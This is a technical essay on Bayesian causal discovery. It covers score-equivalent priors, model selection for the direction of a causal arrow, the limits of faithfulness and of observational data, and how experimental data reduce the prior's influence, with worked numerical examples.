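The Bayes factor between the two causal directions depends only on how common each variable is, not on how strongly they are related. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people take a drug and 500 have headaches. The Bayes factor for "the drug causes headaches" over "headaches cause drug-taking" is 2.8, which gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0.73. If 500 people took the drug and 100 had headaches, the probability would be 0.27. Under these priors, the rate of an effect is a weighted average of two random rates, which pulls it towards one half, while the rate of a cause can be anything. The calculation therefore favours as the cause the variable whose rate is further from one half, which in this example is the rarer one. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) warns that a preference between equivalent graphs can be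 an unintended result of how the investigator parameterised the model.

The BDe (Bayesian Dirichlet equivalent) score prevents this by giving both graphs the same imaginary data. In Heckerman and colleagues' example, the prior is worth 12 imaginary cases: 3 with both X and Y, 3 with X only, 2 with Y only and 4 with neither. The first real case has both X and Y. Its probability is 6/12 × 3/6 under X→Y and 5/12 × 3/5 under Y→X, both equal to 3/12. The uniform priors do not come from a single set of imaginary cases. Under X→Y, they are worth two cases for the probability of X but four for the two conditional probabilities of Y.

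*Overcoming Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inference of Molecular Signalling Networks* (2026) defends equal marginal likelihoods for linear models with normal noise. Its general proof writes a graph's marginal likelihood as a product with one factor per variable. Each factor is the marginal likelihood of the data on the variable and its parents, divided by that of the data on the parents alone. The product is p(x) × p(x, y)/p(x) for X→Y and p(y) × p(x, y)/p(y) for Y→X, and both reduce to p(x, y).

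For continuous variables with linear relations and normal noise, the corresponding score is BGe (Bayesian Gaussian equivalent). Geiger and Heckerman (2002), in *Parameter Priors for Directed Acyclic Graphical Models*, prove that with three or more variables only one family of parameter priors, the normal-Wishart, satisfies their assumptions. The most important are these:

- All graphs with no missing arrows can produce the same set of distributions, and they count as the same hypothesis.
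- A variable that has the same parents in two graphs has the same parameter prior in both.
- In every graph, the parameters that belong to different variables are independent.

With only two variables, the proof needs further conditions. Lungu and colleagues use a two-variable prior of this type. The noise variance and the variance of the cause have inverse gamma priors with scale 0.5 and shapes 3 and 2.5, respectively. The effect has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance equal to the noise variance. In the running example, the prior density at the matching values for Y→X is twice the density at the true values for X→Y. The Jacobian halves this ratio to 1, so the limit is one half.

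Heckerman and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of equal scoring. An investigator who knows more about some variables than others might want a prior worth many imaginary cases for one variable and few for another. For a belief network, this means giving up either score equivalence, Dirichlet priors or the ability to score every graph. The investigator must also still choose the total number of imaginary cases, which strongly affects which graph the score selects, according to *On Sensitivity of the MAP Bayesian Network Structure* (2012).

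Heckerman and colleagues tested the BDe score on a network of 36 variables for managing ventilators in intensive care. Starting from a fairly inaccurate prior network and 100 simulated cases, they learned a network with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 1.6 from the true distribution, compared with 13.6 for a network with no arrows. This is good evidence that the score helps with prediction, but it is not evidence about causal direction, because an equivalent graph with some arrows reversed can represent the same joint distribution.

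Heckerman and colleagues also do not require score equivalence for causal networks. *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks* treats the two directions as separate hypotheses and proposes a weaker condition called likelihood equivalence, under which observational data give both directions equal marginal likelihoods. *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (2020) describes this condition as often reasonable for causal networks. If the data rule out all non-equivalent graphs, an investigator who accepts this condition will end up as confident about the direction as they were at the start.

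### Treating the asymmetry as evidence

In *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection*, Dhir, Power and van der Wilk (2023) reject the requirement that marginal likelihoods be equal. They start from the premise that a cause and the mechanism by which it acts are independent. For example, we can't learn how the body responds to a dose from how doctors distribute doses among patients. If the doctors change their habits, the distribution of doses changes but the response to each dose stays the same. But the distribution of outcomes and the distribution of doses for a given outcome will often both change.

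Dhir and colleagues therefore give X→Y a parameter prior in which the distribution of X is independent of the distribution of Y given X. For Y→X, they make the distribution of Y independent of the distribution of X given Y. Geiger and Heckerman assume the same independence for each graph, but the two groups disagree about whether both directions count as one hypothesis. If they do, a single prior must satisfy independence in both directions, which very few priors do. Dhir and colleagues require independence only in the direction of the hypothesised arrow. They prove that the two marginal likelihoods can then agree for every data set only if each prior still satisfies independence when translated into the other direction.

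This can reveal a direction when the relation is curved. Suppose X is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and Y is X² plus a little noise. Under X→Y, an even distribution for X and one smooth curve are enough to describe the data. Under Y→X, X must be near 0.5 or −0.5 when Y is 0.25, and the two branches must meet as Y approaches zero. The distribution of Y must also have the right shape for X to come out evenly spread. A flexible enough model can represent all this, so the maximum likelihood does not distinguish the directions. But a prior that treats the distribution of Y and the mechanism as independent gives such a coincidence little probability, so the marginal likelihood of Y→X is lower.

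The strength of this evidence varies widely. In the example of the drug and the headaches, the uniform priors already had the independence that Dhir and colleagues want. If nature drew all three probabilities uniformly and independently, an investigator with unlimited observations who always chose the more probable direction would be right in 2(1 − ln 2) of cases, or about 61%. The preference for the rarer variable as the cause would therefore be informative but often wrong.

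Dhir and colleagues give a general formula for this error rate when the priors are correct and the directions are equally probable:

probability of error = ½(1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions over data sets that the priors imply for the two causal directions. It is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical and the method is no better than a coin toss, to 1, when they do not overlap and the method makes no errors. In the drug example with unlimited observations, TV is about 0.23.

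Dhir and colleagues use a much more flexible model. Each variable is an unknown function of random normal noise and, if it has one, its cause. The prior on that function is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that here favours smooth ones. They approximate the marginal likelihood for each causal direction and choose the direction with the larger value. When they simulated 100 data sets of 1,000 observations from the model itself, the estimated error rate was zero.

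### Tests on data from outside the model

That error rate holds only if the priors describe how the data arise. Dhir and colleagues prove that the true error rate differs from the calculated one by at most half the sum of two total variation distances. Each is the distance, for one causal direction, between the real distribution of data sets and the model's. The calculated rate is therefore close to the true one when both distances are small. More observations don't protect an investigator whose priors are wrong, because the distance between two distributions over data sets can't shrink as the data sets get larger. It often approaches 1, and when both distances do, the bound allows any error rate.

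Dhir and colleagues tested the method on five benchmark collections whose data did not come from their model. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, as percentages. Each is the chance that the method ranks a random pair with one causal direction above a random pair with the other, so guessing scores 50. The last two columns give the scores when they compared only one part of the marginal likelihood, either the part for the effect given the cause or the part for the cause alone.

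| Benchmark | Full method | Best rival | Effect given cause only | Cause only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge data, real and simulated | 81.9 | 78.6 | 61.5 | 44.5 |
| Additive and multiplicative noise | 97.7 | 96.0 | 89.7 | 23.3 |
| Random neural networks | 98.9 | 94.3 | 70.3 | 42.6 |
| Functions from Gaussian processes | 89.3 | 91.8 | 21.7 | 83.1 |
| 99 real pairs | 78.3 | 76.6 | 36.2 | 75.7 |

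The method has the best score on four of the five collections. Methods that guarantee identifiability by restricting the model do much worse when the restriction is false. One that assumes linear relations and non-normal noise scores 31.1 on the real pairs and 3.3 on the neural networks, far below guessing. But the flexible model does as well as the restricted methods when their restriction is true. On simulated data with additive noise, it and a model that assumes additive noise both score 100.

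The evidence is weaker on the real pairs, which matter most for practice. With 99 pairs, a lead of 1.7 points over the best rival could easily be chance. The score of 78 is also far below the near-perfect accuracy expected under the model's own assumptions, so the priors evidently do not describe these pairs very well. Comparing only how well the model describes each variable on its own scores 75.7, almost as much as the full method. Most of the success on real pairs may therefore come from a difference in shape between the distributions of causes and effects, as in the drug example. That difference could hold for causes in general or only for the pairs in this collection.

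The later *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression* (2025) replaces the Gaussian processes with Bayesian neural networks. It again gives each direction a prior of one half, so the choice between them depends only on the marginal likelihoods. A 2026 theorem by Lungu and co-authors, including Dhir and van der Wilk, limits this approach in the linear case, where even an unlimited sample leaves the Bayes factor finite.

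Dhir and colleagues also point out that in the linear case, merely rescaling a variable can change the answer. In the running example with a standard deviation of 1 for the effect, the limiting probability of X→Y is 0.69. If the investigator records Y in units half the size, which doubles its values, but keeps the same priors, the limit rises to 0.97. With units twice the size, it falls to 0.36. The limit stays at 0.69 if the investigator converts the priors along with the data, so the problem arises for those who use the same default priors for every data set.

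Dhir and colleagues recommend standardising both variables to mean 0 and variance 1. For a linear relation with normal noise, the effect then equals the correlation in either direction, and the noise variance is also the same. If both directions have the same parameter prior, the Bayes factor is 1. Neither their method nor the BGe score therefore favours a direction on this model, and the two differ only when the relation or the noise leaves some asymmetry after standardising.

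### Reporting a range of answers

Econometricians have long worked with quantities that data can only partly determine. Dale Poirier's *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (1998) divides the prior into a distribution over what the data can determine and a conditional distribution over everything else, and explains that data update only the first.

Suppose a very large study of a treatment loses 40% of its patients. It records a recovery for 20% of all patients and no recovery for another 40%. The overall recovery rate is then 0.2 + 0.4r, where r is the unknown rate among the lost patients, so it lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Recruiting more patients who drop out in the same way will not narrow this range. If an investigator believes that lost patients recover about as often as the others, learning that a third of the others recovered will change their estimate of r. But the estimate changes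 only because the prior links the two rates, and no data from the study can test that link.

The same division applies to causal direction. Observational data determine the joint distribution of X and Y, but they don't change the probability of X→Y given that distribution. This is why the prior already determined the limit of 0.69.

A single prior can make the remaining uncertainty look smaller than it is. Hyungsik Roger Moon and Frank Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, show that in large samples a Bayesian credible interval typically lies inside the range that the data allow. For instance, with a uniform prior on r, the central 90% interval for the recovery rate runs from 0.22 to 0.58. It excludes rates such as 0.21, although the study contains no evidence against them. A frequentist confidence interval has to cover every rate in the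 range with the stated frequency, so it extends slightly beyond the range's ends at 0.2 and 0.6.

Raffaella Giacomini and Toru Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, propose reporting results for many priors. The investigator keeps one prior for what the data can determine and allows every possible conditional prior for the rest. This gives a range of posterior means, which in the patient example would approach the interval from 0.2 to 0.6.

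If the set of priors is unrestricted, the probability of either causal direction can be anywhere from 0 to 1. This range doesn't overstate the evidence, but it gives no information about direction. The analysis can still be informative about effects, since the data show that raising X by one unit either raises Y by 1 on average or does nothing. A narrower set of priors gives a narrower range. If the investigator considers only the exponential priors on the variances and priors on the effect with standard deviations between 0.5 and 2, the probability of X→Y lies between 0.42 and 0.75. The investigator must justify this set just as they would a single prior, but the range shows readers how much the probability depends on which prior in the set is used.

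A range can also be enough for a decision. Suppose someone can raise X by one unit at a cost equal to the value of 0.3 units of Y. The expected gain is between 0.42 and 0.75 units of Y, so raising X is worthwhile under every prior in the set. At a cost of 0.6 units, it is worthwhile under some of the priors but not others. The decision then depends on the prior, and an experiment on X could be worth paying for.

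### What would decide between the approaches

The case for equal scores depends on the two directions being able to produce the same distributions. They can when relations are linear with normal noise or when discrete variables are unrestricted, but not in general. Geiger and Heckerman describe three yes-or-no variables with logistic relations, where graphs with no missing arrows can produce different sets of distributions, so data can distinguish them. *Consistent DAG Selection for Bayesian Causal Discovery under Model Misspecification* (2025) shows that with linear relations and a separate noise scale for each variable, the true graph is identifiable if all the noise is non-normal. In such cases, forcing the scores to be equal would discard evidence. An investigator can check whether the noise looks non-normal, but the check assumes a linear relation, and a curved relation with normal noise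 can look much the same.

When both causal directions can produce the same distributions, what the prior should do depends on whether the investigator's priors describe causes and mechanisms accurately. An investigator could test this by collecting many pairs of variables from one field, with directions already established by experiment, and calculating the posterior for each. If directions given a posterior near 0.7 are correct about 70% of the time, the priors contain real knowledge about the field, and cancelling them out would discard it. If those directions are correct only about half the time, the priors contain nothing useful, and equal scores are better. The benchmark scores do not settle this, because they measure only how well a method ranks the pairs. A method that reported 0.99 whenever it should have reported 0.7 could rank them just as well.

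For most fields, no such collection exists. Dhir and colleagues' results justify looking for asymmetries in curved relations and using them to choose what to test next, but they do not yet justify reporting a posterior of 0.95 from observational data as a settled finding. In that situation, the most defensible report is the range of answers, with equal scores as the default if a single number is required. An experiment that sets X would make the choice much less important, since Lungu and colleagues show that the true direction then receives a growing share of the probability, whatever smooth parameter priors the investigator started with.

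## Whether large observational samples can settle causal questions

With only two variables, observational data often can't determine the direction of a causal arrow, so the conclusion depends on the prior. More variables can change this. In a gas grill, for example, the gas (X) and the igniter (Y) are independent, but they become dependent once we know whether there is a flame (Z). If faithfulness holds and there are no hidden variables, only X→Z←Y fits this pattern.

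Suppose the records also show whether the food is hot (W). Once we know whether there was a flame (Z), the gas setting gives no further information about W. If W caused Z, then gas and hot food would both be causes of the flame, and knowing about the flame would make them dependent. The arrow must therefore run from Z to W. This inference requires the grill to be slightly unreliable, because faithfulness can fail when some variables exactly determine others. *Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification* (Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, 2010) describes how search algorithms repeat such deductions until they can orient no more arrows.

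The same pattern rules out a hidden common cause of Z and W. If U affected both, it would create the path X→Z←U→W, and knowing Z would make X and W dependent. The records therefore show an association between flame and hot food because the flame heats the food.

Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines developed this approach in their 1993 book *Causation, Prediction, and Search*. They proved that, under faithfulness, their algorithms converge on what the independences determine about the graph. They defended faithfulness partly by arguing that exact cancellation has measure zero in ordinary models. Robins, Scheines and colleagues added in *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (2003) that statisticians already rely on faithfulness when they drop a variable from a causal study because its regression coefficient is small.

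*Rabbit Hunting* (Glymour 1999) also lists five practical successes, in which independent evidence supported the algorithms' conclusions. One used 45 observations of marsh grass with 14 measured variables, and the search identified acidity as the only direct influence on growth. The biologist who collected the data believed that salinity mattered too, but a greenhouse experiment, which Glymour's group read about only afterwards, found that salinity had no effect when acidity was constant. The five cases show that the method can work, but a proponent chose them, and without a count of failures we can't tell how often it does.

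### The prior probability of no hidden common cause

Robins and Wasserman (1999), in *The Impossibility of Inferring Causation from Association without Background Knowledge*, argue that the convergence results tacitly assume that the prior probability of "no unmeasured common causes" is positive and not small relative to the sample size. They think that most working epidemiologists, economists and social scientists would give it a much lower probability, because the world contains so many potential common causes. If there were 1,000 candidates, and each independently had a 1% chance of affecting both X and Y, the probability that none did would be about 0.00004.

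The argument applies even to a case that seems favourable to observation. X comes before Y, so Y can't cause X, and a large sample shows no association between them. Under faithfulness, X then has no effect on Y. A Bayesian analysis along the lines that Robins and colleagues summarise goes as follows:

1. The hypotheses differ on whether hidden causes confound X and Y, and on whether X affects Y. Only "no confounding and no effect" predicts an association of exactly zero.
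2. The other three combinations allow a range of associations. When the sample shows none, the Bayes factor against each of them grows like √n, because the range of associations that fit the data narrows in proportion to 1/√n.
3. "Confounding with an effect" and "confounding without an effect" can both produce the same data. The Bayes factor between them levels off at a value that depends on their parameter priors.
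4. Let h be the prior probability of no confounding. If h is small compared with 1/√n, the two confounded hypotheses keep nearly all the probability, so the data say almost nothing about whether X affects Y.

For example, suppose the sample correlation is exactly zero and, under the other three hypotheses, all correlations between −1 and 1 are equally likely. Suppose also that the investigator assigns an effect a probability of one half whether or not there is confounding. The Bayes factor in the second step is then about K = √(2n/π), and the posterior odds of no effect are 1 + h(K − 1).

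| Prior probability of no confounding (h) | Posterior for no effect, n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

An investigator with h = 0.01 needs about 5 million observations to become 95% sure that X has no effect, and one with h = 0.0001 needs about 50 billion. The required sample grows with the square of 1/h, so an h 100 times smaller requires 10,000 times as much data. In the earlier comparison of two exact recovery rates, the required sample grew only with the logarithm of the prior odds.

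If X and Y are clearly associated and nothing else has been measured, the data can't show whether a causal effect, confounding or both explain the association. In this case, the algorithms of Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines return "no conclusion". Robins and Wasserman conclude that observational studies can never reliably establish or rule out small effects, and that even a fairly large association is not enough evidence of causation without knowledge of the subject.

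### Replies to the objection

Glymour, Spirtes and Thomas Richardson replied in the same volume, changing "impossibility" in the title to "possibility". In a 2003 paper, Spirtes and Scheines joined Robins and Wasserman in tracing the disagreement to the prior. They say that an investigator who has reason to think there might be no hidden confounding can give every graph a fixed positive probability, and the posterior will converge, but that it won't converge if the prior makes the absence of confounding sufficiently improbable. In their view, the choice of prior depends on knowledge of the subject.

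Glymour offers a broader defence in a reply to the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. In Texas and Georgia, randomly selected prisoners received payments for six months after their release. A year later, they had been rearrested as often as other released prisoners. The project's leaders nevertheless concluded that the payments reduced crime, but that they also discouraged work, and that the resulting unemployment increased crime by exactly the same amount. Glymour replies that a reasonable prior assigns zero probability to such a perfect balance. He argues that Cartwright's priors would make observational research hopeless, because one can always postulate hidden causes that cancel an association.

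This is a good answer to people who appeal to exact cancellation, but Robins and Wasserman's argument doesn't depend on the cancellation being exact. In the numerical example with 10,000 observations, the confounded hypotheses fit the data only if their parameters nearly cancel, which has a probability of roughly 1 in 80. If h is 0.0001, the absence of confounding is far less likely still. The prisoners' case also has different policy implications from an observational study. The payments left rearrests unchanged overall, whether or not two mechanisms cancelled, whereas confounding in an observational study can hide an effect that would appear if someone intervened.

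A more promising reply is that confounding may be weak even if it is always present. Suppose a hidden cause affects X with strength a and Y with strength c, X affects Y with strength b, all effects are linear, and every variable has variance 1. The correlation between X and Y is then b + ac. If it is zero, b must equal −ac. An investigator who knows that neither a nor c exceeds 0.1 in size can conclude that b is at most 0.01 in size. A large sample helps establish that the correlation is near zero, but the limit of 0.01 comes from knowledge of the subject, and more observations won't lower it.

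*Robust Causal Estimation in the Large-Sample Limit without Strict Faithfulness* uses a prior that allows for many weak interactions as well as strong ones. It addresses a paradox in methods that require a direct link to be entirely absent. With enough data, they usually detect some weak link and make no prediction. Even then, this prior gives a posterior distribution for the effect.

### No sample size fixed in advance

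Robins and colleagues distinguish two guarantees for a causal test that can answer "effect", "no effect" or "no conclusion". The test is pointwise consistent if, for each distribution the assumptions allow, the probability of a wrong answer tends to zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if the largest such probability, over all the allowed distributions, tends to zero. When the question is whether an effect is zero, the second definition counts "no effect" as an error only if the true effect exceeds some chosen size. A uniformly consistent test lets an investigator choose a sample size before the study that keeps the risk of error below, say, 5%, whereas the sample size needed for a test that is only pointwise consistent depends on the unknown truth.

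They illustrate the problem with smoking (X), later disease (Y) and a hidden common cause. If a = 0.9, b = 0.72 and c = −0.8, the correlation between smoking and disease is exactly zero, even though smoking has a large effect. This distribution is unfaithful, but a slight change in c makes it faithful:

| Effect of the hidden cause on disease (c) | Effect of smoking (b) | Correlation | Observations for a 95% chance of detecting it |
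|---|---|---|---|
| −0.79 | 0.72 | 0.009 | about 160,000 |
| −0.799 | 0.72 | 0.0009 | about 16 million |
| −0.7999 | 0.72 | 0.00009 | about 1.6 billion |

However large the sample, some faithful distribution with an effect of 0.72 will look as if there were no effect. Robins and colleagues prove that pointwise consistent tests exist under faithfulness, but that hidden confounding makes uniformly consistent tests impossible. For the same reason, no valid confidence interval for the effect is sure to narrow as data accumulate. In linear models with normal noise, measuring more variables doesn't restore the guarantee. Ruling out hidden variables doesn't restore it either if the order of the variables in time is unknown.

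These results also cover Bayesian tests, but a Bayesian can reply that they describe the worst case. Under a fixed, smooth prior over the parameters, the set of distributions that would mislead an investigator with a sample of size n loses probability as n grows, so the investigator can expect to be misled less and less often. The strength of this reply depends on how realistic the prior is. In systems that regulate themselves, causal effects normally come close to cancelling, and a smooth prior would give this far too little probability. A thermostat, for example, makes indoor temperature almost independent of the weather by heating more on cold days.

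The lecture notes *Causal Inference* declare causal discovery from observational data impossible. They compare the set of unfaithful distributions to a spider web, which has little volume but is so complex that faithful distributions lie arbitrarily close to it. They also object that if three variables had the right independences, the algorithms would rule out every possible confounder of those variables. This is a fair reason to doubt strict faithfulness, but "impossible" is too strong. The theorems rule out a guarantee at a fixed sample size, but they don't settle what an investigator with a well-founded prior can learn.

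Much then depends on how common near-violations are. Suppose that a, b and c are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. In 2% of cases, b + ac lies within 0.02 of zero, roughly the limit of what 10,000 observations can detect. In about two thirds of those cases, the effect b is larger than 0.1 in size. A single test of independence would therefore seldom mislead. But ten variables form 45 pairs, and an algorithm might hold constant any of 256 sets of other variables for each pair, so there are 11,520 possible tests. Caroline Uhler and colleagues showed in 2013 that in linear models with normal noise, nearly unfaithful parameter values can take up a large share of the parameter space, even though exactly unfaithful values have zero volume.

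Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, recover the stronger guarantee of uniform consistency by strengthening faithfulness to exclude certain near-cancellations as well as exact ones. For a Bayesian, this means giving those near-cancellations a prior probability of zero. Because they occupy a positive volume of the parameter space, the investigator can't justify this by saying they almost never happen, and needs evidence about the system under study.

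### Arrows that reverse as the sample grows

The lack of a uniform guarantee would matter less if conclusions only became firmer with more data. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson prove that they need not. In linear models with normal noise, and in models whose variables take finitely many values, any consistent method can be made to reverse its conclusion about an arrow any number of times. Their proof constructs a true distribution that misleads the method at one sample size after another:

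1. Start with a distribution for which the data determine that X→Y. At some sample size, a consistent method must reach this conclusion with a probability of, say, 99%.
2. Add very weak arrows until every pair of connected variables has a direct link. All graphs with no missing arrows are Markov equivalent, so the arrow between X and Y can now point the other way without changing the distribution. Reverse it.
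3. Add a very weak arrow into X from a variable V that had no connections. V and Y are independent but become dependent once we know X, so the data now determine that Y→X.
4. If the added arrows are weak enough, the first sample looks almost the same as before, and the method still concludes that X→Y. In a much larger sample, it must detect the weak arrows and conclude that Y→X.
5. Repeat the construction with another unconnected variable to reverse the arrow again.

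The link between X and Y can stay strong throughout, so the reversals may involve a large effect. The number of reversals depends on how many unconnected variables there are, which is practically unlimited because researchers can always measure something new.

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson also tested four published algorithms on simulated data, with 100 runs at each sample size. As the sample grew, the algorithms tended to return first the true direction, X→Y, then Y→X, and finally X→Y again. One algorithm, which compares scores for whole graphs, stopped returning the true direction but did not readily return the false one until Kelly and Mayo-Wilson adjusted the model. In the adjusted model, X affected Y with a strength of 0.5, while one of the weak arrows had a strength of only 0.005, which takes about half a million observations to detect reliably. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson chose these models to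 produce reversals, so the simulations show that real algorithms are vulnerable to them but not how often they happen in practice.

The theorem covers methods based on posterior probabilities, although a Bayesian can't expect many reversals. A Bayesian's current probability is the average of its possible future values, so someone who is 95% sure of X→Y must put the probability of ever becoming 95% sure that it is false at no more than 5.3%. The probability of both making that reversal and later returning to 95% confidence in X→Y is at most 0.3%. An investigator who expects many weak arrows stays within these limits by taking longer to reach 95%. One who gives weak arrows too little probability may reach 95% early and reverse far more often than expected.

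Some reversals are unavoidable, but Kelly and Mayo-Wilson do not see this as a reason to give up on causal discovery. They argue that the best methods converge on the truth and retract conclusions no more than necessary, and they cite a theorem that methods which systematically prefer simpler graphs do this. A complex graph implies effects that may never appear, so adopting it too early risks an extra retraction. In the simulations, an algorithm called PC briefly favoured one causal direction at about 10,000 observations, although the opposite direction fitted the data equally well. A more cautious version that checked further independences avoided the mistake. Avoiding unnecessary retractions is a useful standard for comparing algorithms, but someone who must act now can't use it to tell whether the current conclusion is about to change.

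### Linear models with non-normal noise

The reversals depend on graphs that can produce the same distribution. In linear models, non-normal noise can prevent this. Suppose that X is evenly spread between 0 and 1, and Y is X plus independent noise with the same distribution. When Y is close to 2, X must be close to 1, but when Y is 1, X can be anywhere between 0 and 1. If X were instead a multiple of Y plus independent noise, the spread of X would be the same at every value of Y. The data therefore favour X→Y.

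Genin and Mayo-Wilson (2020), in *Statistical decidability in linear, non-Gaussian models*, prove that the direction of any arrow in such models is "statistically decidable". For any chosen error rate, such as 5%, some method converges on the truth and keeps its chance of giving a false answer below that rate at every sample size. A consistent method can therefore avoid the reversals, but Genin and Mayo-Wilson leave open whether existing algorithms do.

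Decidability is weaker than uniform consistency, because the method may give no answer until the sample reaches some unknown size. If the noise is almost normal, the asymmetry is hard to detect. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson had already pointed out that such methods avoid retractions by drawing no conclusion until the departure from normality is noticeable. In *Success Concepts in Causal Discovery* (2024), Genin and Mayo-Wilson find that, under several common assumptions, valid decision procedures likewise exist but uniformly consistent ones do not. An investigator who is confident that the relations are linear and the noise is clearly non-normal can thus use a large observational sample to settle a causal direction with a known risk of error, though the sample can't test all of those assumptions.

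### Why randomisation prevents the reversals

Randomising X removes every arrow into it, so Y can't cause X, and no confounding remains that could cancel X's effect on Y. Robins and colleagues point out that the causal effect then equals the difference in outcome rates between the two groups, for which uniformly consistent tests exist.

The investigator can therefore choose a sample size in advance. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far averages are likely to be from their expected values. It implies that 369 people in each group are enough to estimate the effect to within 0.1 with a probability of at least 95%. This sample size is enough whatever the recovery rates are and however many hidden causes affect recovery.

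A trial of that size may miss a small effect, but it is unlikely to miss a large one. As Kelly and Mayo-Wilson explain, experimenters can suspend judgement until they find a significant association, and if a large trial finds none, any effect it missed is probably too small to matter in practice. The error is not limited in this way when an arrow is inferred from observations, because if the arrow reverses, the predicted effect of changing X can go from large to zero.

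## How quickly experiments remove the influence of the prior

A trial of a known size can estimate a single effect whatever the prior. Investigators who compare whole causal graphs usually have trial results and observational data, and want one posterior that accounts for both. In *Causal Discovery from a Mixture of Experimental and Observational Data*, Cooper and Yoo (2013) give a simple rule for combining them, which they first presented in 1999.

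### How experimental cases enter the posterior

In a causal graph with known parameters, the probability of a case is a product of factors, one for each variable. Each factor is the probability of the variable's value given the values of its direct causes. If the experimenter set a variable, Cooper and Yoo replace its factor with 1, because its usual causes had no influence on its value. The case still counts towards the factors of all the other variables, including those that the set variable affects. When the variables take finitely many values and their parameters have Dirichlet priors, the marginal likelihood keeps its usual closed form, except that a case adds to a variable's counts only if nobody set that variable.

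Suppose that 10 of 20 people exercise. Of these 10, 8 sleep well, compared with 2 of the 10 who do not exercise. With uniform parameter priors, the marginal likelihoods of the three graphs, relative to the graph without an arrow, are as follows:

| Data | Exercise→sleep | Sleep→exercise | No arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 observational cases | 15.8 | 15.8 | 1 |
| 20 experimental cases, with exercise assigned | 15.8 | 1 | 1 |
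| Both sets of 20 | 546 | 15.8 | 1 |

The first two rows have the same numbers of people, but only the experiment can distinguish the two causal directions. In the experimental cases, the factor for exercise disappears from every graph, leaving only the factor for sleep. If exercise affects sleep, the two groups can have different rates of good sleep. If sleep affects exercise, or if there is no arrow, both groups must have the same rate, which is a poor fit for 8 out of 10 in one group and 2 out of 10 in the other.

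The 546 in the last row is more than twice 15.8 × 15.8. When exercise affects sleep, the same two rates apply in both data sets, so each set helps predict the other. If the hypotheses have equal priors, the posterior probability that exercise affects sleep is 0.97.

The rule assumes that people do what the experimenter assigns. For trials in which some patients refuse the treatment, Cooper and Yoo add a variable for the assignment, with an arrow to the treatment, and learn from the data how strongly the assignment affects the treatment.

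### When there is an arrow

Lungu and colleagues calculate how fast the posterior converges when observational and experimental data accumulate together. They again consider two variables with a linear relation and normal noise of unknown variance. Of N cases in total, a share η are observational, and in the rest the experimenter sets X to a fixed value x. If there is an arrow between X and Y, and p is the posterior probability of the true graph, then with probability 1

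(1/N) ln[(1 − p)/p] → −D.

The remaining doubt therefore shrinks roughly like e^(−ND), where D depends on the true parameters, on x and on η. D does not depend on the hypothesis prior or the parameter priors, provided the parameter priors are smooth and positive at the relevant values.

Let w be the effect, v the variance of the cause, u the variance of the noise in the effect, and s = w²v + u the variance of the effect in observational data. If X is the cause, the exponent is

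D = ½ ln[ηs + (1 − η)(w²x² + u)] − ½η ln s − ½(1 − η) ln u.

The result follows from the Laplace approximation, which also gave the limit for observational data alone:

1. In a large sample, the log marginal likelihood of a graph is close to its highest log likelihood, minus (k/2) ln N, plus a constant. Here k is the number of unknown parameters, and the constant includes the logarithm of the parameter prior's density at the best-fitting values.
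2. X→Y and Y→X both have three parameters, so the terms in ln N cancel.
3. Y→X can match the observational data perfectly, but it implies that Y has the same distribution whether or not someone sets X. Its best compromise is to give Y a variance equal to the average of Y² over all the cases, which is the expression in the first square brackets. The loss of fit is D per case.
4. The graph without an arrow fits even worse, by a further ½η ln(s/u) per case, so Y→X is the closest rival and determines the rate.
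5. The posterior odds against the true graph are therefore about C × e^(−ND), apart from random variation. Both priors affect only C, which does not grow with N.

If the effect is 1, the cause and the noise each have variance 1, and X is set to 2 in half the cases and only observed in the rest, Y² averages 2 in the observational cases and 5 in the experimental ones, or 3.5 overall. The exponent is ½ ln 3.5 − ¼ ln 2, or about 0.45 nats per case. Raising the hypothesis prior for X→Y from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies the prior odds by 81, which adds ln 81 = 4.39 nats, about as much as ten observations. After 50 observations, the evidence averages about 23 nats with a standard deviation of about 4. With ordinary parameter priors, investigators who started at 0.1 and 0.9 would then almost always both give X→Y a probability above 0.99.

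A bad parameter prior also does limited damage in the mixed design. The prior that favored small effects (a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 1) was very misleading with observational data alone, but here it loses 5.6 nats, which about 12 more observations make up for.

These small numbers depend on a strong effect. With an effect of 0.05, the exponent falls to 0.0025, and it takes about 1,800 observations to offset the 81-fold change in prior odds. The theorem also assumes that both variables have a known average of zero, so an experiment with a single value of X needs no control group. In practice, the baseline would have to come from a control group or the observational cases.

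### When there is no arrow

If X and Y are unrelated, Lungu and colleagues prove that the remaining doubt falls only in proportion to 1/√N. The graphs with an arrow include "no effect" as a special case, w = 0, so they always fit the data at least as well as the graph without one. Their advantage in log likelihood is due to chance and does not grow with N. The comparison therefore depends on the penalty for extra parameters in the first step above. A graph with an arrow has three parameters, one more than the graph without an arrow, so the Bayes factor in favour of no arrow grows like e^(½ ln N) = √N.

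To offset an 81-fold change in prior odds, √N must grow by a factor of 81, so the sample must be 81² = 6,561 times larger. The next table uses the same variances and experiment as before, but X and Y have no arrow between them and no association in the sample. The effect has a normal parameter prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the two directions share the rest of the hypothesis prior equally.

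| Observations | Posterior for no arrow, from 0.1 | From 0.9 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.989 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.996 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.92 | 0.999 | 0.08 |
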